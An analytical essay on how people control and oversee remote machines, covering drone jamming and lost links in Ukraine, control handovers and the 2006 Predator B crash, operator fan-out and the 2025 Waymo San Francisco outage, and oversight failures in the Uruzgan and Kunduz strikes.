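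A distant operator may need a satellite, a ground network and a working account with their providers. The account can stop working without any enemy action. In November 2026, the Kyiv Independent's *'Over 30 killed'* reported that unexplained restrictions on Ukraine's use of Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, were threatening Ukrainian strikes in Russian-occupied territory.

### What jamming changed in Ukraine

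Both sides in Ukraine deliberately break the links to each other's drones. For *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) interviewed a Ukrainian officer, call sign "Secret", whose unit jams Russian drones. He said some drones fly on when they lose the signal, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable one. If a drone turns back, his unit stops jamming, then resumes when the drone comes forward again. Repeating this can keep the drone circling until it runs out of fuel.

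Hobbs's pilot ran into the same problem by accident. Turning back is a sensible response to a random failure, but a weakness when an enemy can choose when the failure happens. Secret also said his unit had sent drones false commands while pretending to be their operators. This is a soldier's account of his own unit's success, though the unit did show the reporters maps of Russian drones avoiding its position.

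A fibre-optic drone has no radio link to jam, because its video and commands travel through a cable thinner than fishing line that it trails behind it. Russia first used these drones on a large scale in its Kursk region in August 2024, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, and Ukraine has since fielded one that can reach about 40 km. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. In November 2026 a Ukrainian presidential adviser warned that Russia was using more cable-controlled Molniya drones, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

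A fiber-optic cable gives the operator a clear picture and lets them steer or call off the attack until the last moment, but someone has to bring the operator's end within range of the target. According to Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym*, operators are 10 to 20 km from where their drones fly, and the only sure ways to stop such a drone are to cut the cable or eliminate the operator. Dowling's *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* reports that the "kill zone", where drones make any movement dangerous, now extends up to 25 km from the line of contact.

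Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, deliberately hunts drone operators. *Situace se otočila. Rusové nasadili obávanou speciální jednotku a likvidují operátory*, an Aktuálně.cz article relaying a Financial Times analysis, says the unit has about 5,000 people and looks for Ukrainian pilots up to 10 km behind the front. A pilot named Dmytro explains that armies can easily replace a drone but struggle to replace a pilot. Pilots now hide their antennas, change launch positions often and move as little as possible.

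The danger gives Ukraine a strong reason to move its pilots back. Dagens' *Ukraine reports first confirmed remote drone interception of Russian Shahed* describes an interception on 24 March 2026 in which pilots far from the launch site brought down a Shahed, a long-range attack drone. A month later, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that more than ten manufacturers had built remote control into their interceptors and that pilots could work from Kyiv, Lviv or abroad (Pakhnyuk, 2026, *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says*).

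Fedorov claimed hits from "hundreds and thousands of kilometers" away but gave no time or place, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says drone operators can down targets from thousands of kilometres away*. A Ukrainian lawmaker said he had flown an interceptor from about 2,000 km away in what he called an experiment. His account shows that a pilot can control the drone over that distance, but not how often such pilots hit their targets.

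Other crews use satellite internet to attack ground targets. For *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, Farrell (2026) watched soldiers in southern Ukraine assemble and launch the Zozulia, a propeller-driven attack drone that an operator can fly from a control room anywhere in the country.

Remote piloting doesn't take everyone out of danger, because ground crews still have to assemble and launch the drones. Rear bases aren't always safe either. Ukraine says it hit a Rubicon base and a drone control point in Berdiansk, 107 km behind the front, on 7 November 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian forces strike elite Russian 'Rubicon' drone unit in occupied territory* (2026). Moving the pilot also doesn't protect the final radio link to the drone.

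Russia has also tried to make the radio link more reliable. Its long-range attack drones now carry cameras and use mesh networks, according to *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026). In a mesh network, each radio can pass on messages for the others, so a signal may have another route if one link fails.

Software can also take over for the final approach. The operator selects a target on the video, and the software keeps the drone heading for it if the picture breaks up. This helps because the link often fails at the end of an attack, when the drone drops behind hills or buildings or comes close to a jammer protecting the target.

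| Arrangement | Where the operator can be | What the operator decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Within radio range | The whole flight, including the final approach | Jamming, and enemies who locate the transmitter |
| Fibre-optic cable | Near the end of the cable, often 10–20 km from the drone | The whole flight, including the final approach | Operators within the enemy's reach |
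| Satellite or internet | Hundreds of kilometres away or more | The flight for as long as the connection lasts | Jamming, outages and restrictions by the provider |
| Software for the final approach | Any of these places | The target, but possibly not whether to call off the attack | The drone may follow the wrong object, or the scene may change |

### What the drone may do alone

Once jamming cuts the link, an operator 5 km away has no more control than one 2,000 km away. The drone's behavior then depends on what its operator decided beforehand, including what it was allowed to do on its own.

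For example, an operator might select a military truck 20 seconds before impact and lose the link five seconds later. If the truck pulled up beside an ambulance in the remaining 15 seconds, the operator could not steer the drone away. A drone set to finish the attack without a link would continue unless its software could recognise the ambulance and was programmed to stop.

The operator could instead require the drone to break off its attack whenever it lost contact. This would spare the ambulance, but the enemy could then protect any truck by jamming the drones that approached it. A commander who refuses to let drones finish an attack alone therefore has good reason to choose fibre-optic cable, even though it puts operators in more danger.

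If a drone were allowed to search for its own target, the operator would decide even less, choosing only an area and a type of target while the software chose the specific target. By the US definition, this would be an autonomous weapon. Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive on such weapons, if an uncrewed platform with semi-autonomous weapons lost contact, the weapons could engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

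A Ukrainian anti-drone gun turret detects incoming drones, tracks them and calculates their paths by itself, according to Forsal.pl. The operator decides only whether to fire, and presses a button to authorise the shot. An operator who has lost contact with an attack drone can't do this, so any authorisation has to come before the link fails.

Operators of civil drones face the same problem with lower stakes. Before NASA's Ikhana flew over wildfires in 2007, planners identified more than 280 sites where it could crash-land if its engine failed. Hobbs notes that the pilot might still need to check that the chosen site was clear of people, and might lose the link as the aircraft descended. The pilot would then have to decide early or leave the decision to the software.

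### Three ways to hand over control

A handover can take place between neighbouring control stations or between different countries. Hobbs distinguishes three ways of doing it.

| Style | What happens | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Seamless | Control switches instantly from one station to the other | The new station's settings take effect at once |
| Overlapping ("make before you break") | Both stations can command the drone for a time | The two pilots may send conflicting commands |
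| With a gap ("break before you make") | The old station disconnects before the new one connects | Nobody can command the drone, perhaps for several seconds or longer |

A handover with a gap is a short, planned lost link. Some systems already used this kind of handover when Hobbs wrote, but the US Federal Aviation Administration had said in 2013 that it would not accept such handovers for future flights in civil airspace.

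All three styles can go wrong if the two control stations have different settings. One pilot told Hobbs's team about a handover during ground checks. The first station had the parking brake on and the engine idling, while the second had the brake off and the power at 80%. When control switched, the engine revved up and the aircraft jumped over the blocks holding its wheels.

### The Predator B crash near Nogales

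The same kind of mismatch destroyed a Customs and Border Protection Predator B early on 25 April 2006, while it was patrolling near Nogales, Arizona. A pilot employed by its manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from a control station at an airfield in Sierra Vista. The station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a Border Patrol agent who operated the camera.

Each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. On the pilot's console, the forward position let fuel flow to the engine and the middle position cut off the fuel. On the other console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle, which locked the iris.

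The pilot began his second turn at the controls at 3 a.m. Soon afterwards his console froze, and he decided to fly from the camera operator's. The checklist required him to match the two consoles' levers first and to have a pilot in each seat. He was in a hurry and did neither, leaving the lever in the middle.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | The data show the lever in the stop position |
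| 03:33:01 | An engine-failure warning appears |
| 03:35:03 | The control station loses all data from the aircraft |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The pilot noticed the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The warning appeared on a crowded display, and the alarm had the same tone as every other alarm. A technician heard it and thought it meant the satellite link had failed. The pilot concluded that the second console had frozen too. On the technician's advice, the crew switched off the ground transmitter to make the aircraft start its lost-link procedure.

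The crew therefore cut a working link to start a procedure that called for the aircraft to climb, although it had no engine power. To save its battery, the aircraft had already shut down its backup satellite link and its transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and height to air traffic controllers. It glided below the line of sight of the ground antennas and crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody. The pilot's former instructor came from a nearby building and saw that the levers were in the wrong position, but by then nobody could restore contact.

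The safety board named the pilot's failure to use the checklist as a probable cause, along with the absence of an instructor from the control station. The agency had allowed him to fly only if an instructor was in the room. He had 519 hours on the Predator A, whose console has no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B, and his training record showed he had not completed the handover exercises.

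The board also blamed the way the agency and the manufacturer ran the programme. A log recorded 16 console freezes since the previous December, two of them just before this flight, and staff had come to treat them as routine. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) adds that the engine of a similar drone had stopped in 2004 after the US Coast Guard switched operating positions, though that crew restarted it. Investigators believed the Nogales pilot could have done the same if he had recognised the failure quickly. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study by Carrigan, Long, Cummings and colleagues, found many underlying errors that the board's report had not addressed.

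The fallback route for a lost link differed from the one aviation authorities had approved, and the pilot did not tell controllers about the change, according to SKYbrary's *Autonomous Operations Basics* (2025). Controllers expected the aircraft to follow the route it had flown after earlier lost links, and could not find it.

The handover failed when the second console's lever position replaced the first one's without anyone comparing them. The two consoles were in the same room, so distance was not the cause. After the crash, the board learned of a proposed design change that would block a transfer while the lever positions differed. This would be better protection than a checklist because it would still work when the pilot is in a hurry.

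### Passing control between cockpit and centre

CSIS's proposal to let the mission decide who commands a drone would add handovers, and with them more chances for a mismatch. If each transfer goes wrong with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* transfers is:

chance of an error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose, using invented rates, that one routine transfer of control in 1,000 goes wrong. A long flight with ten crew changes then has about a 1.0% chance of an error. Four more transfers, between a cockpit and a control centre, would raise that to 1.4% if they were equally safe, or to 4.9% if one in 100 of them went wrong because the fighter pilot was busy or someone was jamming the link. The conditions of a transfer could therefore matter more than the number of transfers.

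Handovers happen even when drones are always controlled from the same kind of place. A control centre changes crews during long flights, and a fighter pilot may have to take over a drone that someone else launched and hand it over to someone else before landing.

Giving a drone a task, such as guarding an area, removes one source of error because a new commander has no throttle or fuel lever to match. But the new commander still has to know the current task, its limits, which targets the previous commander approved and what the drone will do if the link fails. Suppose a centre tells a group of drones to return to a set point if they lose contact, and a flight leader then takes them 200 km away. Unless someone updates the plan, the leader has the same problem as the crew whose aircraft would have flown into high ground.

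Engineers could store these settings aboard the drone and have each new commander confirm them before taking over. The drone would then keep its existing orders through the transfer instead of adopting the new control station's settings. The software would also have to verify the new commander's identity, because an enemy could pose as the new commander.

Handovers can also catch mistakes. In Hobbs's example, the incoming crew noticed that the lost-link plan was outdated, which the first crew had missed. A careful briefing gives a second person a reason to question the plan, but a pilot in the middle of a fight may have no time for a briefing. The added risk of a handover therefore seems acceptable when planners schedule it for a quiet part of a mission, but much harder to justify when it happens suddenly during combat.

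### Measuring outages and transfers

Air forces and civil operators could start by checking their flight records to find out how long each loss of link lasted, what the drone did and whether its preset plan was still safe. The lengths of the outages would show how many detours a longer timer would prevent, but not how a drone would cope with jamming, because an enemy can change tactics in response to the timer. Testing that would require exercises in which one team jams the drones and tries to exploit their fallback behaviour.

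For attack drones, testers could cut the link at different times before a simulated impact and change the scene in some runs, for instance by moving a civilian vehicle next to the target. They would count how often the drone carried out an attack that an operator with a working link would have stopped, and how often it abandoned one that the operator would have wanted. Commanders could use the two counts to weigh the drawbacks of letting the drone finish an attack alone against those of forbidding it.

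An experiment could compare three handovers using the same drones and software: between two crews in one centre, from a centre to a fighter in calm flight, and from a centre to a fighter in simulated combat. Researchers would plant mismatches, such as an old lost-link plan or a target the first commander had cancelled, and count how many the new commander missed. If fighter pilots in combat caught as many as the relief crew in the centre, handover risk would be a weak objection to moving control. If they missed far more, commanders would have good reason to decide before the fighting starts who will control each drone.

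## How many machines one person can supervise

A control centre saves staff only if each operator supervises several drones, since one operator per drone takes about as many people as one pilot per cockpit. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia expect future air-taxi and cargo companies to need operators who can each supervise several aircraft to keep costs down (Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, 2023, *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*). A fighter pilot has less attention to spare for drones than an operator on the ground, because the pilot must also fly an aircraft.

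### The fan-out estimate

*Fan-out* is the number of machines that one person can handle. A common way to estimate it, which *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* applies to drones, is:

machines per person = 1 + neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time)

- *Neglect time* is how long a machine can work acceptably without anyone's attention.
- *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to deal with the machine before leaving it alone again.
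- *Waiting time* is how long the machine waits for help, because the person is busy or hasn't noticed that it needs any.

Suppose a drone can inspect a pipeline for 120 seconds before it needs 30 seconds of help. While it works alone, its operator has time to help four others, so one person can supervise an estimated 1 + 120 ÷ 30 = 5 drones. If each drone also waits 30 seconds for help, the estimate falls to 1 + 120 ÷ 60 = 3.

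Each drone needs 30 seconds of the operator's time in every 150, or 20%, so five drones would keep this operator busy every second. *Interruptions in Multi-Vehicle Supervision (DRACO)* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024) cites earlier research suggesting that performance drops significantly when people are busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the operator could supervise only three drones, even if none of them ever had to wait.

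The formula also leaves out the time an operator needs to regain awareness of a drone's situation after switching to it. If that takes 15 seconds, each interaction lasts 45 seconds and the estimate falls from 5 drones to 3.7.

Averages also don't show whether requests arrive together. An operator can comfortably help five drones if they need help at different times, but if a storm reaches all five at once, the last one waits two minutes while the operator deals with the other four.

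### From two drones to seventy-six

NASA Langley researchers started with one drone per operator and still found lapses in attention. In two studies, with six and seven operators flying simulated and real drones, feedback included a report of a lost link that went unnoticed until after the flight. In 2022, one operator controlled one real and one simulated aircraft at once. Politowicz and colleagues report that the operator needed more information about whichever aircraft was not selected on the screen, and that pop-up alerts interfered with switching between aircraft. They recommend a one-click switch and a check of which aircraft is selected before any command is sent. The crew were researchers rather than study participants, so the trial tested the control station and did not measure how many drones a person can handle.

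The Langley team later flew five drones at once, with a separate supervisor for each, and then simulated one person supervising several, according to Aerospace America. Operators said they could not monitor several vehicles at once and would need automation to do the routine work so they could attend to emergencies. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display.

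One consultant who attended their presentation took this as the first practical indication of a limit, at about four aircraft. The evidence for that number is weak because the ten-vehicle version was a static mock-up. Operators gave their opinions of it, but nobody measured how well they supervised ten moving aircraft. Politowicz told the magazine that the results might not apply to every kind of drone operation.

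A further Langley study tests what supervisors know about the aircraft they are watching, rather than what they think they could manage. Its 30 planned participants watch recordings of two or four highly automated air taxis. A memory task interrupts them for varying lengths of time, and the researchers stop the recording to ask questions such as where each aircraft is and where it is heading. When Chancey and Politowicz presented the design in October 2024, they had tested eight people but reported no results. They describe an earlier experiment in which students watched up to three videos. Interruptions reduced the students' understanding of what was happening but did not significantly affect what they perceived.

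The same presentation gives "it depends" as the answer to how many vehicles a person can handle. It lists earlier estimates ranging from two drones to 12 missiles, and mentions that one operator at the delivery company Zipline can cover 24 drones.

A study of pilots at Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, shows how much the number of drones one person can supervise depends on the job. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had six Wing pilots supervise simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth in hour-long sessions. Each pilot did one session with about 30 drones in the air and another with an average of 76. During each session, crewed aircraft flew into the area, and near the end the weather turned bad enough that the pilot was supposed to pause operations.

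The researchers estimated workload from the pilots' heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. It generally stayed in the normal range, with no significant difference between the two fleet sizes. They had also built a computer model in which workload grows more and more slowly as drones are added:

workload = workload for one drone × (1 + 0.5 × ln(number of drones))

By this formula, supervising 76 drones is only about 18% more work than supervising 29. But the full model predicted that even 29 would overload pilots, and the sensors did not show that overload.

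Adams and colleagues write that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. Six pilots are too few to support that claim. Every pilot also supervised the larger fleet second, so practice could have hidden some of the extra difficulty. Wing, which helped run the study, benefits if regulators allow many drones per pilot. The pilots often took some time to notice the new weather report, and a few still hadn't paused operations when researchers questioned them more than two minutes later.

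The study shows that a trained person can supervise dozens of drones without obvious strain if each drone needs almost no individual attention. Wing's pilots spent most of their time looking at a display of crewed air traffic and had to be ready to pause the whole operation. NASA's operators, by contrast, worried about keeping track of ten separate vehicles. In the formula's terms, a Wing drone's neglect time is close to the length of its flight.

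### A pilot with a cockpit to manage

A fighter pilot cannot give all of their attention to drones. If flying the jet and fighting take 60% of the pilot's time, 40% is left for drones. Drones like the ones in the pipeline example need 20% each, so the pilot could direct two. If combat cut the drones' neglect time from 120 seconds to 30, each would need half of the pilot's time, and the pilot could not keep up with even one. Combat would probably also make the pilot's own aircraft more demanding.

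In 2022 the aerospace company Collins set up a mock fighter cockpit on a conference showroom floor, and a journalist used it to direct six simulated drones. Roza describes the mission in *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots*. When one drone's jamming equipment failed, the former F-15 pilot running the demonstration touched the screen to give its job to another. A third drone could no longer drop bombs, an enemy shot down two more, and a cyberattack disabled the weapons on the journalist's own aircraft. Software kept recalculating the chance of success and suggesting next steps, which the pilot could accept or override.

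The demonstration shows why a pilot might want such software, but Collins was promoting its own product and nobody measured the journalist's workload. The accounts of the F-22 and F-35 tests don't include workload measurements either, and the Air Force gave no figures to support its claim that pilots flying with XQ-58A drones had less to do. These demonstrations show that pilots can send commands to drones, but not how many drones a pilot can direct while flying well.

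Better design could let one person supervise more drones. Penney told Roza that the F-4 of the 1960s needed a second crew member to manage its sensors and weapons, whereas the more advanced F-15 mostly flies with one, because engineers found ways to give pilots more information without overloading them. She also complained that the Air Force was leaving fighter pilots out of the development of collaborative combat aircraft. If she was right in 2022, the people who best knew how much attention a pilot could spare had little say in designing the drones.

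### Too little to do

Machines that rarely need help can instead leave the operator with too little to do. A drone that needs 30 seconds of attention an hour gives a fan-out of 120, but an operator with only one such drone is idle for the other 59 and a half minutes. Attention tends to decline during long, quiet missions. Chancey and Politowicz note that people can lose track of a situation through boredom and complacency as well as overwork, which fits the experience of the Predator crews and the Uber operator.

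The Wing study could not test this. Its sessions lasted only an hour, something unusual happened in half of the ten-minute blocks, and the researchers asked the pilots a question about every two minutes. A pilot on an uneventful eight-hour shift gets no such reminders to look at the screen.

Giving a bored operator more machines to supervise could help, until requests start to pile up. A company can also let its staff stop watching and respond only when a machine sends a request, as Waymo does. But then nobody is watching a machine that is in trouble and has failed to detect it.

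### Forty-three cars per agent

Waymo's February 2026 figures of about 70 agents on duty and 3,000 cars work out to about 43 cars per agent. This doesn't mean each agent watches 43 cars. The 70 agents include the Event Response Team, whose work with police or after a collision can take much longer than answering a question, and some of the cars will be parked or charging at any given time.

The ratio is not very informative without the frequency of requests, which the companies refused to give Senator Markey. The table shows how many agents would be busy on average at different request rates if all 3,000 cars were driving and each answer took 30 seconds. The request rates and the 30-second answer time are invented.

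| Each car asks for help | Requests per hour | Agents busy |
|---|---|---|
| Every 4 hours | 750 | 6 |
| Every hour | 3,000 | 25 |
| Every 20 minutes | 9,000 | 75 |
| Every 10 minutes | 18,000 | 150 |

The same 70 agents would be mostly idle in the top row and far behind in the bottom row. Under these assumptions, the fan-out formula shows that an agent with 43 cars can keep up only if each car runs for an average of at least 21 minutes (42 × 30 seconds) between requests. Even a fleet that meets this average over a year could have an hour when most of its cars need help at once.

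### The San Francisco outage

That happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that traffic lights began to go dark at about noon and that the cars coped well for several hours. The cars' requests for confirmation at dark junctions began to back up at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

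Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the state's definition of a car that could not proceed without outside help. Waymo says that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a city hearing in March 2026, gives a different number of robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, more than 1,500. That can't be right if only 829 cars were there, and the figure probably counts stops rather than cars. According to the summary, staff or emergency workers also had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, which fits Waymo's percentage. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes,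 and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

Before the hearing, Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in its rules. That claim is hard to reconcile with a 40-minute delay to an ambulance.

Waymo has not said how many requests came in or how many agents were working, so the figures here are hypothetical. If 70 agents take 30 seconds over each request, they handle 140 a minute. If 1,000 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits about seven minutes. Agents would answer only 280 cars within two minutes, leaving 720 that might count as stoppages under California's definition. If cars kept sending 150 new requests a minute, the queue would grow by ten every minute.

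Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate here, because the cars sent the confirmation requests as their software was designed to do. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these requests out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A rule that was safe for a small fleet could overwhelm the staff of a larger one, even though each car was behaving as designed.

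Waymo has since added an alert for staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark an area as having a blackout, which tells the cars there why the signals are dark and reduces the number of requests they send. This shortens the queue more than hiring a few extra agents would, because one decision replaces hundreds of separate answers. However, one wrong decision could affect every car in the area.

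### Deciding which machine needs attention first

In the hypothetical queue, a car in 900th place would wait more than six minutes, even if it were blocking an ambulance, unless someone moved it up. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had created a "triage-type" system for operational problems. According to SFCTA, the company would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster, or give its ratio of remote staff to cars. Two weeks earlier, Waymo had published worldwide figures from which that ratio can be calculated.

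*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Purdue University and Toyota that uses an AI language model to decide which cars need a person soonest. Each car sends a short message with nearby road markings, the objects around it and its planned path. The model describes the scene for the operator and rates its urgency from 0 to 10, where 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is immediate danger. The description is meant to reduce what the researchers call the "context-switch cost", the time an operator needs to work out what is happening after switching to another car.

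The messages are about 1/625 the size of the equivalent camera images, so a centre could check many cars without receiving video from all of them. In tests on recorded driving data, the system had a 19.9% lower rate of intervention failures than a standard model given the same kind of information as text. Peng and colleagues created the bad plans by swapping in manoeuvres from other recorded drives, so the errors may differ from those of real self-driving software. The model also took 4.4 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow when a car is about to hit something.

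The system would have been little help in San Francisco. A car stopped at a dark signal is safe but inefficient, so hundreds of waiting cars would all score about 5 on the researchers' scale. The score covers only one car and its surroundings, so it leaves out the car's effect on the rest of the city. Smith noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggested in his post for Stanford CIS that staff might have to free particular cars first. Ranking the waiting cars well would require a map of which cars are blocking others and where ambulances need to go. The system also relies on what each car has detected, so it can't warn an operator about a pedestrian the car has missed.

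Drone researchers have tried showing operators less information instead of ranking it. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed 26 students recordings of simulated search missions with several drones. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all. The researchers then changed the display to show a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence in its decision was low. This helps operators focus on doubtful cases, but a drone that is confidently wrong gets less scrutiny. In one of the recordings, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it.

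### Finding the real limit

Fleet records could replace the invented numbers in these examples. NASA planned to collect neglect and service times from the operations of Loon, Alphabet's internet-balloon company, in its 2020 financial year. Slides about the plan also mention a delivery project that aimed for one operator per four vehicles at first and four operators for 400 later. The records would need to show how requests cluster as well as their average frequency, because a centre that can handle the average rate can still fail when many requests arrive at once. Regulators could ask robotaxi companies for their longest waits as well as their typical ones, and require them to simulate a citywide blackout before they expand.

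An experiment could have the same operators supervise 4, 10, 30 and 80 simulated drones in varying order. Requests would arrive evenly in some sessions and all at once in others. Some shifts would last eight quiet hours and include one failure that the software did not report. Researchers would count wrong answers and missed failures, and measure how long each drone waited. Fighter pilots could do the same test in a flight simulator, starting with two drones, while researchers also measured how well the pilots flew and fought. If the pilots flew worse with two drones, a fighter leading ten, as in CSIS's example, would need much more capable software or a second person in the cockpit.

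## Who can watch, correct and review the operator

A second person in a fighter's cockpit would share the work, and would also give the pilot someone who could notice a mistake. Oversight, the ability of someone other than the operator to check what the operator and the machine do, comes down to four abilities:

- to see what the operator sees
- to stop an action before it does harm
- to correct the operator's beliefs or choices
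- to reconstruct events afterwards

A person may be able to watch, correct or review the operator without being able to do the other two. For example, an analyst may see a mistake coming but lack the authority to stop it, while a general who has that authority may not know that anything is wrong.

| Ability | Control centre | Operator on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| See | Several people can share the operator's screen | Crewmates can see, but people elsewhere need a link |
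| Stop | A supervisor can speak to the operator at once | A crewmate can object at once, but headquarters has to get through by radio |
| Correct | Lawyers, analysts and relief crews can advise | Crewmates can advise, but a single-seat pilot has none |
| Reconstruct | The control station can record video, commands and conversation | Recorders aboard can do the same if they work and survive |

The centre looks better in nearly every respect, mainly because it has room for more people. A military lawyer, for example, can sit near the officers who approve attacks.

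An operator on the spot can act before anyone else sees the problem. Suppose a pilot identifies a target and orders a drone to attack it within ten seconds. If the picture takes one second to reach headquarters, an officer there has nine seconds to understand it and get any objection to the pilot.

Two American attacks in Afghanistan test the comparison. The military investigated both in detail and released much of what it found.

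### Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010 two US Army helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province and killed as many as 23 civilians. A Predator crew in Nevada had been following the vehicles for more than three hours. Video analysts at an Air Force base in Florida watched the same video and typed their observations to the crew. The crew reported by radio to a US special forces team on the ground. The team's commander feared that the vehicles were bringing fighters to attack his troops, and he approved the helicopters' attack.

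Major General Timothy McHale, who led the official investigation, found that the commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were going. McHale blamed the Predator crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" for depriving the commander of vital information. The analysts had reported children among the passengers. A recording of the crew's conversation shows that they doubted this, and they later described the children to the ground team as adolescents. McHale also blamed command posts in Afghanistan for failing to give the commander the evidence and analysis that the vehicles were not a threat.

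Many people could watch, and the analysts could also try to correct the crew. But the ground commander decided whether to attack, and the analysts' warnings reached him through the people who doubted them. Everyone had hours to think, so delay was not a factor, and a voice line from the analysts to the ground team might have helped more than a faster satellite link.

The helicopter crews, who were closest, stopped firing when they saw people who appeared to be women. This is one reason to have operators at the scene, although the crews had opened fire based on other people's reports.

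Reconstructing what happened worked much better than preventing it. McHale's team could trace how a report that children were present became weaker as it passed from one person to the next, because they had the video, the typed messages and the crew's recorded conversation.

### Kunduz, 2015

Early on 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship, a crewed aircraft that circles its target and fires from its side, attacked a hospital in the city of Kunduz. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, counted 42 dead. No drone took part, but about a dozen people were aboard the aircraft above the target, so the case is a good test of how much oversight people provide by being present.

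General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, announced the main findings that November, and US Central Command released a redacted report in April 2016. The crew meant to attack a government intelligence building that the Taliban had seized, several hundred metres from the hospital. They had taken off in a hurry, without the usual briefing or the list of protected sites, which included the hospital. During the flight an electronic failure left the aircraft unable to send video or exchange email and other electronic messages, though the crew could still talk by radio.

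The crew believed that a missile had threatened them and moved farther from the city, which made their targeting system less accurate. The coordinates they had for the intelligence building led them to an open field. They looked for a nearby building that matched the description from Afghan troops, and chose the hospital. When the gunship returned to its original orbit, the coordinates lined up with the correct building, but the crew kept trusting the description. The American commander on the ground could not see either building.

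| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 02:07 | The crew tell headquarters they are about to attack, and give the hospital's coordinates |
| 02:08 | The gunship opens fire |
| 02:20 | An officer at Bagram air base takes a call from MSF, which reports that its hospital is under attack |
| 02:37 | Headquarters realises the mistake, after the gunship has stopped firing |

The missing video explains only part of the failure. Headquarters had authority over the aircraft, a working radio, the list of protected sites and the coordinates, but nobody there checked the coordinates against the list in the minute before the attack. Campbell said the loss of video and messages added to the confusion, as did a belief at headquarters that troops on the ground needed immediate help. After MSF called, headquarters took another 17 minutes to work out what was happening, and by then it was too late to stop the attack.

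The people aboard the gunship did not correct one another either. They saw no hostile activity at the hospital, according to Campbell, yet they fired on it for about half an hour.

A computer aboard the aircraft or at headquarters could have compared the coordinates with the list in a fraction of a second. Such a check would be inexpensive and well suited to drones, since software already processes their target data. It would not have helped in Uruzgan, because a list of protected places cannot include a family travelling by road.

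The two cases do not show which arrangement works better, because the aircraft and missions differed and both attacks went badly enough to be investigated. If an analyst's objection stops an attack, there are no deaths to investigate and usually no public report, so nobody outside the military can count how often oversight works.

### When more people watch

Uruzgan is hard to explain if every additional observer makes a mistake less likely. A rough formula helps:

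chance that a warning works = chance that someone notices × chance that the decision-maker hears of it × chance that the decision-maker acts in time

Suppose, with invented figures, that the three chances are 80%, 50% and 50%. The warning then works 20% of the time. Adding observers until somebody always notices raises this only to 25%. Keeping the original observers and giving them a line on which they always get through raises it to 40%.

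Extra observers watching the same video may not notice much more. If three people each have a 30% chance of missing a child, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the child only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But if the picture is blurred, they will probably all miss the child for the same reason. Adding a person who sees the scene from another angle helps more than adding a fourth person at the same screen.

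Crowds can also make it unclear who is in charge. Control stations for large drones may have to hold technicians, camera operators and maintenance staff as well as pilots, and Hobbs relays reports that staff sometimes gather there when something goes wrong in flight. One remote pilot said that "in manned aircraft it is clear who is in command," but that several people feel responsible for a drone. Hobbs calls these reports anecdotal and says it is unclear how the extra people affect the crew's work.

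People monitoring a drone operation may be less likely to report a problem if they know others are watching too. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Drone crews have training and assigned duties that these students lacked, but an analyst who notices a problem could easily assume that someone closer to the decision has noticed it too.

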